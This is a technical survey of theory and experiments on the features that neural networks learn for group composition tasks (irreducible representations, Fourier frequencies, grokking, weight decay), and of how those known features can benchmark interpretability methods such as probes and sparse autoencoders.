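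He and colleagues offer the argument as an explanation of their observations, not as a theorem. Their theorem on how neurons divide among irreps covers only abelian groups of odd order. If the same argument holds for addition with an even modulus, the alternating wave should attract fewer neurons than any other frequency, because its block has one dimension and each of the others has two.

The bias towards small irreps affects how fast neurons grow. Neurons aligned with the sign irrep grow fastest, so a few of them can start contributing to the output while many neurons aligned with three-dimensional irreps are still small. With squared loss, the sign irrep's term then disappears from the utility, so training no longer pushes neurons that have not yet settled on an irrep towards the sign irrep. Learning an irrep early may therefore reduce its final share of neurons.

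Marchetti and colleagues tested the order on the symmetries of a triangle, with one-hot inputs and sequences of two to five elements. The networks learned the sign irrep before the two-dimensional one, and the interval between them grew with sequence length. The initial scale and learning rate also differed between lengths, so length may not account for all of this growth. They call the effect subtle for two elements and suggest that this is why earlier experiments did not find a consistent order.

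### Fifty networks trained on S5

*A Toy Model of Universality* reports those earlier experiments, which tested whether networks trained on the same task learn the same features. The networks had 128 hidden ReLU neurons and were trained on 40% of the multiplication table of S5, with strong weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. The training was repeated with 50 random seeds.

The non-trivial irreps of S5 have dimensions 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. Most networks ended with two of them, usually the sign irrep and the standard irrep, a four-dimensional one that comes from permuting five coordinates. The other four-dimensional irrep (the standard one multiplied by the sign) and the two five-dimensional ones appeared less often. The six-dimensional irrep never appeared.

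In one network trained this way, the sign irrep entered the output after about 250 passes through the data and the standard irrep after about 50,000. At the end, 7 neurons used the sign irrep, 119 used the standard irrep and 2 were always off. None used the other four non-trivial irreps. Removing the standard irrep's product terms from the hidden layer raised the loss from 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing. Removing the sign irrep's product terms raised it only to 0.0009.

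The theory of small initial weights predicts the order in which irreps appear in this run, but not the length of the delay. With one-hot inputs, the sign irrep scores 1 and a four-dimensional irrep scores 0.5, so neurons that start equally strong and aligned should become active at times that differ by a factor of 2, not 200. Much of the delay probably comes from training on only part of the table, since the network first memorized its examples.

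The preference for the standard irrep is also hard to explain. Its character is 4 at the right answer and 2 at the best wrong answers, which differ from the right one by a swap. Multiplying the character by the sign gives the character of the less popular irrep. This turns the 2 into −2, so other wrong answers become the best, with a score of 1. The less popular irrep therefore has a gap of 3 instead of 2 at the same norm. Adding half the sign character to the standard character also produces a gap of 3, so a network that already has the sign irrep can give the standard irrep an equal gap, but not a larger one. The trilinear score doesn't favour either irrep, because multiplying u, v and w by the sign exchanges the two irreps' terms without changing their size.

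The results also depended on the architecture. Across seven groups, transformers consistently kept fewer irreps than the simpler networks, despite having more parameters. Varying the number of hidden neurons from 32 to 256 in the S5 experiment had no noticeable effect on which irreps the networks learned. Some small networks learned the sign irrep but replaced it late in training with one of higher dimension.

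### Competition between frequencies

Differences in dimension can't explain every missing irrep. For addition modulo an odd number, all the frequencies have blocks of the same size, yet the transformer that Nanda and colleagues analyzed kept only 5 of 56. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) studied which frequencies survive. Their network's embedding assigns 128 trainable weights to each number, and the weights for both inputs pass through two hidden layers of 100 neurons. With strong weight decay, three to five frequencies usually survived in the embedding, and the others shrank almost to zero.

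To test how much the initial embedding matters, they took ten random embeddings and trained 50 networks from each, with new hidden layers and new training data every time. The correlation between a frequency's initial strength in the embedding and its survival rate was 0.85. They then changed the initial strength of one frequency without changing the others. The frequency almost always survived if it started much stronger than the rest, and rarely if it started much weaker. This intervention is better evidence that initial strength affects survival than the correlation is.

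The change in a frequency's strength during the first few steps also helped predict whether it would survive. A linear classifier using this change and the initial strength separated survivors from non-survivors with 83.8% accuracy. But initial strength doesn't fully determine which frequencies survive. In another test, Ding and colleagues gave two frequencies substantial strength and all the others almost none. The stronger one always survived, but in some runs a frequency that had started near zero survived instead of the other strong one.

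This competition differs from the one that He and colleagues describe. In their network, each neuron has its own weight vectors, so a frequency that is weak in one neuron may be strong in another, and a wide network ends up with all frequencies. In the network of Ding and colleagues, all the hidden neurons take their input from the same embedding, so a frequency that disappears there is lost to the whole network. If the embedding weights are independent and normally distributed, the initial strength of a frequency typically differs from the average by only about 9%.

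Frequencies also depend on one another. When Ding and colleagues removed all but one frequency, the network could not solve the task. With two frequencies the loss was still high, and with three it was close to zero. More frequencies survived when the modulus was larger or the embedding had more dimensions.

### The disagreement that remains

Networks that resemble those in the theorems keep most or all irreps, while the networks in *A Toy Model of Universality* and those of Ding and colleagues keep only a few. The activation function alone doesn't explain the difference, since Morwani and colleagues found a nearly uniform distribution of frequencies for addition modulo 71 even in a ReLU network trained with an ordinary L2 penalty.

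The conflict is clearest for the six-dimensional irrep of S5, which none of the 50 networks in *A Toy Model of Universality* learned. This irrep has the greatest advantage under the initialization argument because its block has 36 of the 119 non-trivial dimensions. Large irreps also have the most neurons in the maximum-margin construction for S5 and in the quadratic networks that Morwani and colleagues trained.

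Limited width may be part of the reason. The explicit quadratic construction uses 432 neurons for the six-dimensional irrep, and these networks had only 128. But the construction also uses 250 neurons for a five-dimensional irrep, and some of the networks learned one anyway. The two sets of experiments also differ in regularization strength, whether the networks have an embedding layer, and the share of the table used for training, so they can't show which difference matters.

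An experiment on S4 could separate the explanations. One could train quadratic networks with 1,000 neurons on the full table, starting from the same random directions at initial scales spanning several orders of magnitude. For each irrep, one would record when its character reaches half its final strength in the output, what that final strength is, and how many neurons align with the irrep. One would also record the neurons' lengths, because with very small initial weights some neurons may align with an irrep but never grow.

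If the theory of small weights is right, reducing the initial scale should make the order clearer, with the sign irrep first, then the two-dimensional one, then the three-dimensional ones. To test the initialization argument, one could adapt Ding and colleagues' intervention by rescaling the blocks of each initial weight vector so that every irrep starts with the same largest singular value. The three-dimensional irreps should then lose much of their advantage in the number of neurons. Adding a small L2,3 penalty would test the margin prediction, since the shares of cubed length should approach those in the table even if the numbers of neurons don't change.

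Finally, one could repeat the runs with strong weight decay. If all the irreps enter the output and some later disappear, weight decay is removing irreps that the network had learned. If some never enter, weight decay is preventing the network from learning them.

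## How the conclusions depend on activation, width, loss, regularization and data

Most of the theorems assume a two-layer network, a polynomial activation and training on every possible input. The table compares the main theorems on learned features. In the table, M is the number of group elements, d is the dimension of an irrep, and Σ is a sum over the non-trivial irreps. In the row on sequences, Σ counts each conjugate pair once.

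| Theorem | Architecture | Activation | Width | Loss or norm | Data | Initialization | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact invariance (*Harmonics of Learning*) | Complex weights, unitary symmetries | Several | Any | None | None | None | Each unit is an irrep up to a linear map |
| Morwani and colleagues, addition modulo p | Two layers | x² | 4(p−1) | Maximum L2,3 margin | Full table | None | One frequency per neuron, all frequencies present |
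| Morwani and colleagues, groups with real irreps | Two layers | x² | 2Σd³ | Maximum L2,3 margin | Full table | None | One irrep per neuron, all irreps present under a condition on characters |
| Morwani and colleagues, parity of k bits | Two layers | xᵏ | 2^(k−1) | Maximum L2,k+1 margin | All inputs | None | Equal-sized weights on the relevant bits, zero elsewhere |
| Li and colleagues, sums of k numbers | Two layers | xᵏ | 2^(2k−2)(p−1) | Maximum L2,k+1 margin | All inputs | None | One frequency per neuron, all frequencies present |
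| Tian, any finite group | Two layers | x² | Any | Squared loss, approximate gradient | Full table | Random | Each local maximum of a neuron's energy lies in one irrep or conjugate pair |
| He and colleagues, addition modulo p | Two layers, shared input weights | x² | Large | Cross-entropy | Full table | Small, one frequency per neuron | Neurons keep their frequency early in training and their phases align |
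| He and colleagues, any finite group | Two layers | x² | Any | Approximate cross-entropy, fixed lengths | Full table | Uniform on the sphere | Each neuron converges to one irrep and its conjugate |
| Marchetti and colleagues, sequences of k elements | Two layers | Polynomial of degree k | (k+1)2ᵏ Σd^(k+1) | Squared loss | All sequences | Vanishing | Irreps appear one at a time, if active neurons stay aligned |

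### ReLU and other activations

ReLU networks learn slightly less pure waves than quadratic networks do. Morwani and colleagues trained a ReLU network with an ordinary L2 penalty on addition modulo 71 and measured how much of each neuron's input power was at its strongest frequency. The shares clustered around 0.9, compared with almost exactly 1 in the quadratic network.

He and colleagues trace the impurity to the gradient. Suppose that a neuron has the same input wave cos(wa + φ) for both inputs, with w = 2πk/p. The sum of its two input weights is

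cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = 2 cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ) cos(w(a−b)/2).

To find the update to the output weight for an answer c, we sum the activation over all pairs with a + b = c. With a quadratic activation, the sum is a constant times cos²(wc/2 + φ), which equals ½ + ½cos(wc + 2φ). Apart from the constant term, the sum contains only the neuron's own frequency, w.

A ReLU equals (z + |z|)/2, so the push has the shape |cos(wc/2 + φ)| instead. The kinks in this curve add every multiple of the frequency w. The push at 2w is 1/5 as strong as at w, and the push at 3w is about 1/12 as strong.

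For the input weights, a similar calculation gives only odd multiples. If the phases are aligned, the push at three times the frequency is 3/5 as strong as the main one, and at five times it is 1/7 as strong. The leakage falls off roughly as the inverse square of the multiple, but the third harmonic in the input weights is not negligible. (The proposition in the paper attributes the odd multiples to the output weights, but the derivation and the experiment both put them in the input weights.)

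These ratios hold for a large modulus and a single gradient step from a pure cosine, so they don't give the shape of a fully trained neuron. In an experiment modulo 23, after 30,000 steps, a neuron that started at frequency 1 had small components at frequencies 3 and 5 in its input weights and at 2 and 3 in its output weights. Multiples of a frequency wrap around the modulus, so modulo 23, three times frequency 9 is frequency 4.

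He and colleagues also replaced the activation of their trained ReLU network for addition modulo 23 without retraining it. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x|, x², x⁴, x⁸ and the exponential function, but fell to about 4% (chance level) with x or x³. Because the input phases are spread around the circle, a neuron with phase φ has a counterpart with phase of about φ + 180 degrees. Both have the output phase 2φ, so the odd part of the activation cancels between them and only the even part affects the answer.

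This is good evidence that a quadratic activation captures how the trained ReLU network computes, but weaker evidence about training. He et al. report that ordinary gradient descent is often unstable with quadratic activations, because a few neurons with well-aligned phases grow much faster than the rest and dominate the output. Their theorem for general groups avoids this problem by fixing the lengths of the weight vectors.

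Tian extends the result on local maxima to activations of the form ax + bx² with b > 0. Among the pairs with product c, each group element appears exactly once as the first input and once as the second, so the linear term contributes the same total to every answer and disappears when the mean is subtracted. The extension covers the first two terms of GeLU's expansion near zero, x/2 + 0.40x². The argument relies on the full multiplication table, because the linear terms no longer cancel exactly when pairs are missing.

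### How many neurons are enough

The margin and small-weights theorems each give a width sufficient for their explicit networks. The formulas differ but give similar widths in small cases.

| Construction | Addition modulo 11 | S3 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin, as stated in the theorem | 40 | 18 |
| Small weights, any quadratic polynomial, general formula | 60 | 108 |
| Small weights, activation x², simplified for these groups | 30 | 18 |
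| Tian, complex weights | 20 | 34 |
| Lookup table, two neurons per pair | 242 | 72 |

The general small-weights formula from Marchetti and colleagues gives a larger number of neurons for two reasons. It allows polynomials with a linear term, which doubles the number, and it counts extra phase copies even for real irreps, which don't need them. For addition modulo 11, the smaller maximum-margin construction with six neurons per frequency also needs 30 neurons. Tian's number for modular addition is lower partly because each complex weight contains two real numbers.

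For a prime modulus, the six neurons of a single frequency are enough to give the correct answer the highest score, so width affects the margin more than the accuracy.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, by McCracken and colleagues, predicts that networks with trainable embeddings or more than one hidden layer need only on the order of log n frequencies for addition modulo n, and its experiments support this.

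A short calculation shows why a logarithm is plausible. If m frequencies are chosen at random, the probability that the average of their cosines at a given wrong answer exceeds ½ falls exponentially with m. There are n − 1 wrong answers, so a constant multiple of log n frequencies is enough to keep all of these averages below ½ with high probability. A network with these frequencies has at least about half the maximum margin at a fixed L2,3 norm.

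More frequencies still help when the number of neurons is fixed. He et al. built networks with 128 neurons of equal strength for addition modulo 23 and varied the number of frequencies.

| Frequencies | Average cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.029 |
| 8 | 0.00000003 |
| 11 (all) | 0.000000000000007 |

The loss also depends on the phases. With all 11 frequencies but phases confined to a range of 72 degrees, the loss was 4.82, worse than the 3.14 expected from random guessing.

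### The norm can change the number of frequencies

Splitting one neuron into several copies with the same total output does not change the L2,3 norm used in the margin theorem. Ordinary weight decay penalizes the squared L2 norm, which favours concentrating the weights in fewer neurons. If n best neurons have equal lengths and a total L2 norm of 1, their average lead is proportional to n × n^(−3/2) = 1/√n.

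The choice of norm can change which of two networks has the larger margin. For addition modulo 113, a network with all 56 frequencies and six neurons per frequency has 336 neurons, while one with only the five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found has 30. At equal L2,3 norm, the smaller network has 48% of the larger one's margin. At equal L2 norm, its margin is about 60% higher than the larger one's, because it divides the weights among fewer neurons. The prediction that every frequency appears therefore depends on the norm.

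For a ReLU network without biases, the output has degree 2 in the weights, so the ordinary L2 norm matches this degree and doesn't penalize using more neurons. This may explain why Morwani and colleagues found nearly equal numbers of neurons at every frequency in their ReLU network with an L2 penalty. A transformer multiplies more layers of weights, so L2 weight decay could favour fewer frequencies there. That would fit the few frequencies Nanda and colleagues found in their transformer, but the calculation for a two-layer network doesn't prove that weight decay has this effect in transformers.

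### Exact solutions for squared loss

Squared loss has a fixed target for every score, so unwanted waves have to cancel even when they don't change the answer. Gromov's explicit weights cancel them only approximately, because the weights' random phases leave an error that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of neurons.

Tian's earlier paper, *Composing Global Optimizers to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets* (2024), constructs exact finite-width solutions for abelian groups. It uses a squared loss that is unaffected by the mean of the scores. In the Fourier basis, this loss depends on the weights only through certain sums over neurons. Each term in these sums is a product of three Fourier coefficients, two from the input weights and one from the output weights. In an exact solution, the sums for matching frequencies must equal a target value, and the others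 must be zero.

These sums make it possible to combine partial solutions. Two groups of neurons at the same frequency can be combined into a new network that has one neuron for each pair of neurons, one from each group. The new neuron's Fourier coefficients are the products of the pair's coefficients. Each sum for the new network is then the product of the corresponding sums for the two groups, so an unwanted sum is zero in the new network if it is zero in either group.

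For example, two neurons with phases (0°, 0°, 0°) and (0°, 180°, 180°) for u, v and w remove the terms that come from squaring a single input. Three neurons with phases (t, t, 2t), for t = 0°, 120° and 240°, remove the unwanted products of the two inputs. Combining the two sets by multiplying their coefficients, which adds their phases, gives 2 × 3 = 6 neurons that remove everything except the desired wave. Tian reports that about 95% of the solutions found by gradient descent matched the theoretical constructions exactly.

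When both inputs share the same weights, the choice of loss also affects whether single-frequency neurons can be optimal. With shared weights, the waves that produce the secondary peaks at 2a and 2b have the same phase factor as the desired wave, so single-frequency neurons cannot remove them without removing the desired wave too. These neurons can still be optimal under cross-entropy despite the peaks, but an exact fit under squared loss would require either separate weights for the two inputs or some neurons that mix frequencies.

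### Training on part of the table

Tian shows that a random sample of the table can preserve the generalizing features. If the number of training pairs is at least a constant times

d² M log(M/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the energy function on the sample keeps its local maxima for irreps of dimension d. For modular addition, this grows as M log M, so the required share of the table shrinks roughly as (log M)/M. The rate is hard to improve, because about M log M random pairs are needed before every possible answer has appeared once.

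Tian tested this scaling with 2,048 neurons on cyclic groups and products of cyclic groups, with 20 runs per setting. As the groups grew, the share of the table at which test accuracy jumped from near 0 to near 1 followed the predicted curve.

The factor d² may help explain why none of the 50 networks in *A Toy Model of Universality* learned the six-dimensional irrep of S5. The sufficient sample for this irrep is 2.25 times as large as for a four-dimensional one and 36 times as large as for the sign. Even with a constant of 1, it would be about 20,000 pairs, but the full table has only 14,400 and the networks trained on 40% of them. But the bound is only a sufficient condition, so a smaller sample does not necessarily remove the irrep.

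Mohamadi and colleagues prove a bound of about p^(5/3) pairs for any network with a large enough margin, whatever features it uses. Without constants and logarithms, p^(5/3) is 21% of the table for p = 113, while Tian's M log M is 4%. Both shares shrink as the group grows, whereas kernel methods need a constant share. Only Tian's result also identifies the features the network learns.

Even if a good local maximum survives, training may not find it. On addition modulo 127 with 20% of the pairs, Tian found that Adam reached Fourier features with learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002. With a rate of 0.005, it moved to solutions that had higher energy but did not generalize. This sample was about five times M log M, so the constant in the bound matters in practice.

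In the extreme case where every training pair has the same answer, memorization is the only local maximum. The best neuron responds only to the most frequent pair if the activation is quadratic, but spreads its weights over many pairs with activations such as ReLU. Quadratic and ReLU networks can therefore memorize in different ways even if they learn similar features from the full table.

### Weight decay and delayed generalization

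Tian's account also explains how weight decay can trigger grokking. The output layer learns first, and weight decay keeps it slightly short of a perfect fit, because smaller weights reduce the penalty enough to offset a small error. The remaining error produces a gradient in the hidden layer that is proportional to the weight decay and points towards features related to the answer. Without weight decay, a wide enough network can fit the data perfectly, which makes the gradient vanish.

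Tian tested this on addition modulo 71 with 2,016 training pairs and 2,048 neurons, which is enough neurons for the output layer to fit the data without new features. Averaged over 15 runs, the network generalized late with a weight decay of 0.0002 and did not generalize without weight decay.

Weight decay is not always necessary. The gradient also carries a useful signal before the output layer has finished fitting, so small initial output weights, a large initial learning rate or a loss that slows the fitting can give the hidden layer enough time to learn. The theorems of He and colleagues for the full table don't use weight decay.

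He et al. observed a somewhat different sequence on addition modulo 23, training on 75% of the pairs with strong weight decay. At the end of memorization, the neurons already had a dominant frequency, with noise at the other frequencies. The network had not yet generalized, although its test accuracy was about 70%. It used the same weights for both inputs, so it got (b, a) right whenever it had memorized (a, b). It failed completely on test pairs whose mirror image was also missing from the training data.

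After memorization, the dominant frequencies kept growing while weight decay removed the others, and the test loss fell sharply. From about step 10,000, weight decay dominated and accuracy slowly approached 100%. So feature learning began during memorization in this run, whereas in Tian's idealized first stage the hidden layer barely changes. In both accounts, weight decay can help turn a fit of the training pairs into a general solution.

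### Deeper networks and transformers

Tian sketches how the analysis might extend to deeper networks. While the layers above are random, the gradient that reaches the lowest hidden layer is a randomly reweighted version of the useful signal. The lowest layer also receives the actual inputs, so it can start to learn. The next layer then receives meaningful features and starts to learn. This argument assumes wide random layers and does not determine which features the upper layers learn.

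For transformers, the evidence is mainly experimental. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on addition modulo 59 in which letters could stand for numbers. For example, the network could be given b = 17 and then have to compute b + 19. The training data left out about 30% of the number pairs in every form, and the network reached 99.4% accuracy on a test set of these pairs.

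In the trained network, attention retrieved the numbers and passed them to a layer of 512 hidden neurons, which did the addition. The inputs to these neurons closely matched a sum of two cosines, one for each number, with the same frequency and separate phases. The two-layer theorems predict this pattern for u and v. When Exoo and colleagues isolated the part of the network that adds, it gave the correct sum for 99.94% of all number pairs.

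The network learned to add plain numbers before it learned to look up letters. In separate runs with different amounts of data, it needed at least about 25% of the number pairs to generalize to the rest within 30,000 steps. That is about 870 pairs, or 3.6 times M log M, but results for a single modulus M don't show how the requirement grows with M. The detailed analysis covers only one training run, so it shows that Fourier features can emerge inside a larger computation but not how reliably they do.

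## Using the derived features to test interpretability methods

Interpretability methods use a trained network's weights and activations to try to explain what it computes. They are hard to check on a language model because nobody has an independent list of the features they should find. For group composition, the group determines the irreps, and the theorems predict how neurons use them. Researchers can therefore list the expected features before training a network, then check whether a method finds them.

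A particular network may not have the predicted features, so the first step is to look for them directly in its weights. Three measurements cover most of the theory:

- The share of a neuron's squared weight length that lies in its strongest irrep. For comparison, a random vector has an average of 13% in a given four-dimensional irrep of S5.
- The ratio of the second-largest singular value to the largest in each Fourier matrix at that irrep, which is zero for rank one.
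- The cosine similarity between the output matrix W and the product VU of the input matrices, which for modular addition tests the phase rule.

Measuring a whole layer doesn't show how many frequencies each neuron uses. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports that, after training on addition modulo 97, the five strongest frequencies held 98.5% of the embedding's power in a transformer and about 75% in two feedforward networks. The lower share doesn't contradict the theorems, because each neuron can use one frequency while the network as a whole uses more than five.

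### Matrix products or cosets

*A Toy Model of Universality* describes group networks as computing their answers in three steps. The embeddings turn the inputs into matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), the hidden layer multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and the output layer computes the character χ(abc⁻¹) for each possible answer c. In the S5 network that the paper examines most closely, the sign irrep and the four-dimensional standard irrep accounted for almost all the variance of the input embeddings and 84.8% of the variance of the output scores. A linear map recovered the 4 × 4 matrices ρ(ab) from the hidden layer with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸.

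In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained 128 networks of the same design on S5 and 100 on S6. They explained the networks differently, using subgroups, which are subsets of a group that are themselves groups, such as the 24 permutations in S5 that leave object 1 in place. Multiplying every element of a subgroup by the same permutation gives a coset, such as the 24 permutations that send object 1 to 5.

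For most neurons, the input weights were nearly constant on each coset of some subgroup, and the variance within cosets was less than a millionth of the total. Removing every neuron without a coset pattern left the accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks. Stander and colleagues found no evidence that the hidden layer multiplies matrices, except for the sign irrep, whose matrices are single numbers.

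A pair of coset neurons on S5 can test whether the product ab sends 1 to 5. Let the five objects have the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. Let u(a) be the value of the object that a sends to 5, and let v(b) be minus the value of the object to which b sends 1. Since b acts first, u(a) + v(b) is zero exactly when ab sends 1 to 5. One ReLU neuron with these weights and another with the opposite signs together produce |u(a) + v(b)|. When this is positive, the output weights raise the scores of all answers that don't send 1 to 5. With 25 such pairs, one for each start and destination, the network can identify the whole permutation.

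### Why the same features fit both explanations

The five numbers in this example add up to zero, so u and v lie in the standard irrep. The coset neuron is a rank-one aligned neuron of the kind He and colleagues derive, with u(a) = r\*ρ(a)q, v(b) = q\*ρ(b)p and w(c) = r\*ρ(c)p. Here q is the list of five numbers, r marks object 5, and p marks object 1 with a minus sign. The output weight w(c) is −0.8 for answers that send 1 to 5 and 0.2 for all others.

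We also can't tell from the hidden layer whether a network uses ρ or only tracks cosets. If the 25 pairs were perfect on/off switches, their outputs would be the entries of the 5 × 5 permutation matrix of ab, with 0 and 1 exchanged. A linear map can turn this matrix into ρ(ab), so a probe (a simple model trained to read a chosen quantity from activations) would find ρ(ab) even in a network that only tracks cosets. The output scores would also match those of a network that uses ρ, because combining the switches amounts to counting the objects that c and ab send to the same place. This count is χ(abc⁻¹) + 1, where χ is the character of the standard irrep.

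Modular addition has a similar ambiguity. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes two algorithms that start from the same circular embeddings. The Clock algorithm multiplies the sines and cosines of the two inputs. The Pizza algorithm averages the two points on the circle and then needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily compute. The average's distance from the centre is |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, so a single frequency gives a weak signal for some pairs.

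*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* treats both kinds of network as approximate versions of one algorithm, which identifies a number from the cosets that contain it. The frequencies alone can't distinguish such networks, so *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) compares how the phases of the two inputs are related across neurons.

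### Testing explanations with interventions and proofs

Stander and colleagues supported the coset explanation by changing trained networks and checking the effects. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues repeated these interventions on addition modulo 53 and got similar results, even though the coset explanation can't apply to this group. Since 53 is prime, its only subgroups are the identity alone and the whole group.

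| Change to the network | S5 accuracy | S5 loss | Modulo 53 accuracy | Modulo 53 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 0.000002 | 99.55% | 0.071 |
| Swap the embeddings of the two inputs | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| Reverse the sign of both embeddings | 100% | 0.000002 | 99.69% | 0.066 |
| Reverse the sign of the left embedding only | 0% | 22.4 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 4 × 10⁻¹³ | 99.88% | 0.0045 |

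The improvement with the absolute value follows whenever the odd part of the activation cancels across neurons, which also happens in networks for modular addition. Stander and colleagues had considered the improvement a strange property that only the coset explanation predicts.

Wu and colleagues combine the two explanations. In their account, the neurons of an irrep share one vector q, while p and r come, up to sign, from a finite set of vectors that the group permutes. For the standard irrep of S5, this set can have five vectors, one per object, which gives 25 combinations of p and r. They prove that a single weight vector has this form exactly when it lies in one irrep and is constant on cosets. Neither property implies the other. For example, the function that is 1 on a coset and 0 elsewhere is constant on cosets but doesn't lie in one irrep, because it also contains the trivial irrep.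 The standard character lies in one irrep but isn't constant on cosets.

They also found that the Fourier matrices were close to rank one and that the output matrix was nearly proportional to the product of the input matrices. He and colleagues later derived both properties for quadratic networks. The finite sets are an additional finding, since the theorems allow p and r to point in any direction.

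The sets may also explain why the networks in *A Toy Model of Universality* learned the standard irrep more often than its product with the sign. The smallest set for the product has ten vectors, so a complete circuit needs 100 neurons, compared with 25 for the standard irrep, and those networks had only 128. The smaller an irrep's smallest set, the more often the networks learned that irrep.

To test the account, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that proves a lower bound on a network's accuracy:

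1. It builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It computes the idealized network's margin. By symmetry the margin is the same for every input pair, so one evaluation is enough.
3. For each pair, it bounds the difference between the real and the idealized scores. If the margin exceeds this bound, the real network must be right on that pair.

They applied this to 100 networks trained on S5. Checking every pair directly took 2.20 seconds on average and found an accuracy of 100%. The program took 0.75 seconds and proved a lower bound on accuracy that averaged 50.4%. The bound was at least 95% for 45 of the networks and zero for about half. In many of the failures, q varied between neurons or some combinations of p and r were missing. Excluding these networks, the average bound was 91.7%. A similar program based on the coset explanation gave a bound of zero for every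 network.

A high bound is strong evidence that the explanation describes the weights closely. A bound of zero is weaker evidence against an explanation, since the estimates in the proof may be too loose. The coset explanation also leaves many weights unspecified, so its program must assume worst-case values for them.

### Giving and removing the predicted subspace

Jeong and colleagues used irreps to intervene in training. Their networks had one hidden ReLU layer and trained on 40% of the S5 table. All 20 runs memorized the training pairs within 390 steps, but the median run took 64,050 steps to reach 95% accuracy on the other pairs.

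Restricting the embeddings at every step to the 16-dimensional block of a four-dimensional irrep, one of the two smallest candidates from the projector theorem, reduced the median to 150 steps. Projecting the initial embeddings once and then training freely was nearly as fast, at 240 to 270 steps. The delay also disappeared on 12 groups with up to 720 elements and in transformers with up to 12 layers.

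The controls suggest that the particular subspace matters, not just its size:

- Networks restricted to a random subspace of the same dimension never fitted the training pairs.
- Rotating the initial embeddings towards a random subspace did not shorten the delay.
- Networks restricted to half of the irrep's block never generalized.
- Networks restricted to the 16 directions of greatest variance in a trained network's embeddings generalized, but stalled at 97% accuracy until the missing directions were restored.

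The last control also tests principal component analysis (PCA), a common way to look for important directions without knowing them in advance. PCA found most but not all of the right subspace.

Removing one 16-dimensional block would not make the task impossible, because other irreps can also distinguish all the permutations. Jeong and colleagues therefore removed every irrep except the trivial one and the sign. All even permutations then have the same embedding, as do all odd ones. The network can use these embeddings to determine only whether ab is even or odd, which leaves 60 possible answers, so its accuracy over the full table can't exceed 1/60. In general, the maximum accuracy at predicting the product is one divided by the number of elements that the remaining irreps can't distinguish from the identity.

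With the output weights restricted in the same way, all ten runs got exactly 149 of the 8,640 test pairs right, the number calculated from the data split. Across 163 combinations of group, task and irreps, the average relative difference between the final accuracy and the predicted ceiling was 3%.

The ceiling holds for any network, so these results confirm the calculation but don't show which features an unrestricted network uses. In the unrestricted runs, a median of 90.5% of the embeddings' squared length ended up in the standard irrep's block. But eight of the 20 runs ended with only 33% to 58% there and still generalized fully.

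Rotating the embeddings towards the right subspace at step 5,000 cut the delay by a factor of 2.2. This supports the authors' view that the delay is the time training takes to find the subspace. They acknowledge that they can't explain their formula for the length of the delay, or why unrestricted networks always learned the standard irrep rather than the other four-dimensional one. The neuron counts of Wu and colleagues suggest a possible reason.

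### Sparse autoencoders, probes and clustering

A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, where each entry, or latent, has one direction. No one seems to have published scores for sparse autoencoders against the derived irreps, and related tests give only indirect evidence.

Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional Execution Manifolds in Transformer Learning Dynamics*, trained transformers to add marked numbers in a sequence, modulo 8 or 16, and applied sparse autoencoders to the trained models. Typically three to five of several hundred latents correlated strongly with properties such as the number of marked positions. Setting these latents to zero barely changed the accuracy. Xu concludes that the addition is spread over several dimensions and that sparse autoencoders don't isolate it. However, removing a few latents is weak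 evidence for this if many of them represent one feature together, and the paper doesn't compare the latents with Fourier features.

This can easily happen with a circle. Two directions are enough to span its plane, but *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports that autoencoders trained on points of a circle can slightly reduce their loss by covering the circle with more latents, each active on a shorter arc.

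Training an autoencoder to reconstruct activations can also favor the wrong features. In the S5 network from *A Toy Model of Universality*, the terms in ρ(a) and ρ(b) explained about 77% of the variance of the standard irrep's neurons, the ρ(ab) terms explained 11%, and 12% was unexplained. Removing everything except the ρ(ab) terms did not change the loss. An autoencoder could therefore reconstruct almost 89% of the variance and miss the only part that matters for the answer.

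Probes and clustering have done well where the right answer is known, but they relied on known representations. The linear map that recovered ρ(ab) used the known matrices. Wu and colleagues used the known irreps to extract the vectors p and r, then found tight clusters among them with k-means, a standard clustering method.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) makes a direct comparison on a network whose true features are known by construction, though the network wasn't trained on a group task. A transcoder, which imitates a layer's computation instead of reconstructing its output, matched the true feature vectors better than a sparse autoencoder did, with an average cosine similarity 52.6% higher.

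### A fair test

Comparing the single directions a method finds with the true features works when each true feature is one direction. For irreps, this comparison can give a correct method a low score, because any basis of the irrep's block is equally valid, so it is fairer to compare subspaces.

One could train networks on several groups, confirm from the weights which irreps they use, and give the interpretability method only the activations, with the group elements relabelled at random. The inner product of each direction the method returns with the embedding of every element defines a function on the group. This function should be computed before any ReLU in the method, since a ReLU would add other irreps. The method must also group its directions into features without using the irreps, because a large dictionary would otherwise span the whole space.

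Let P be the projector onto the r-dimensional true subspace, and Q the projector onto the s-dimensional subspace that the method returns. Then tr(PQ)/r measures how much of the true subspace the method found, and tr(PQ)/s measures how much of the returned subspace is correct. Neither score depends on the choice of basis. The scores for the standard irrep of S5 would be as follows.

| Returned subspace | Share found | Share correct |
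|---|---|---|
| The 16 matrix entries, in any basis | 1 | 1 |
| Indicators of the 25 cosets "sends i to j", with means removed | 1 | 1 |
| Half of the block | 0.5 | 1 |
| Random 16 dimensions, on average | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| All 120 dimensions | 1 | 0.13 |

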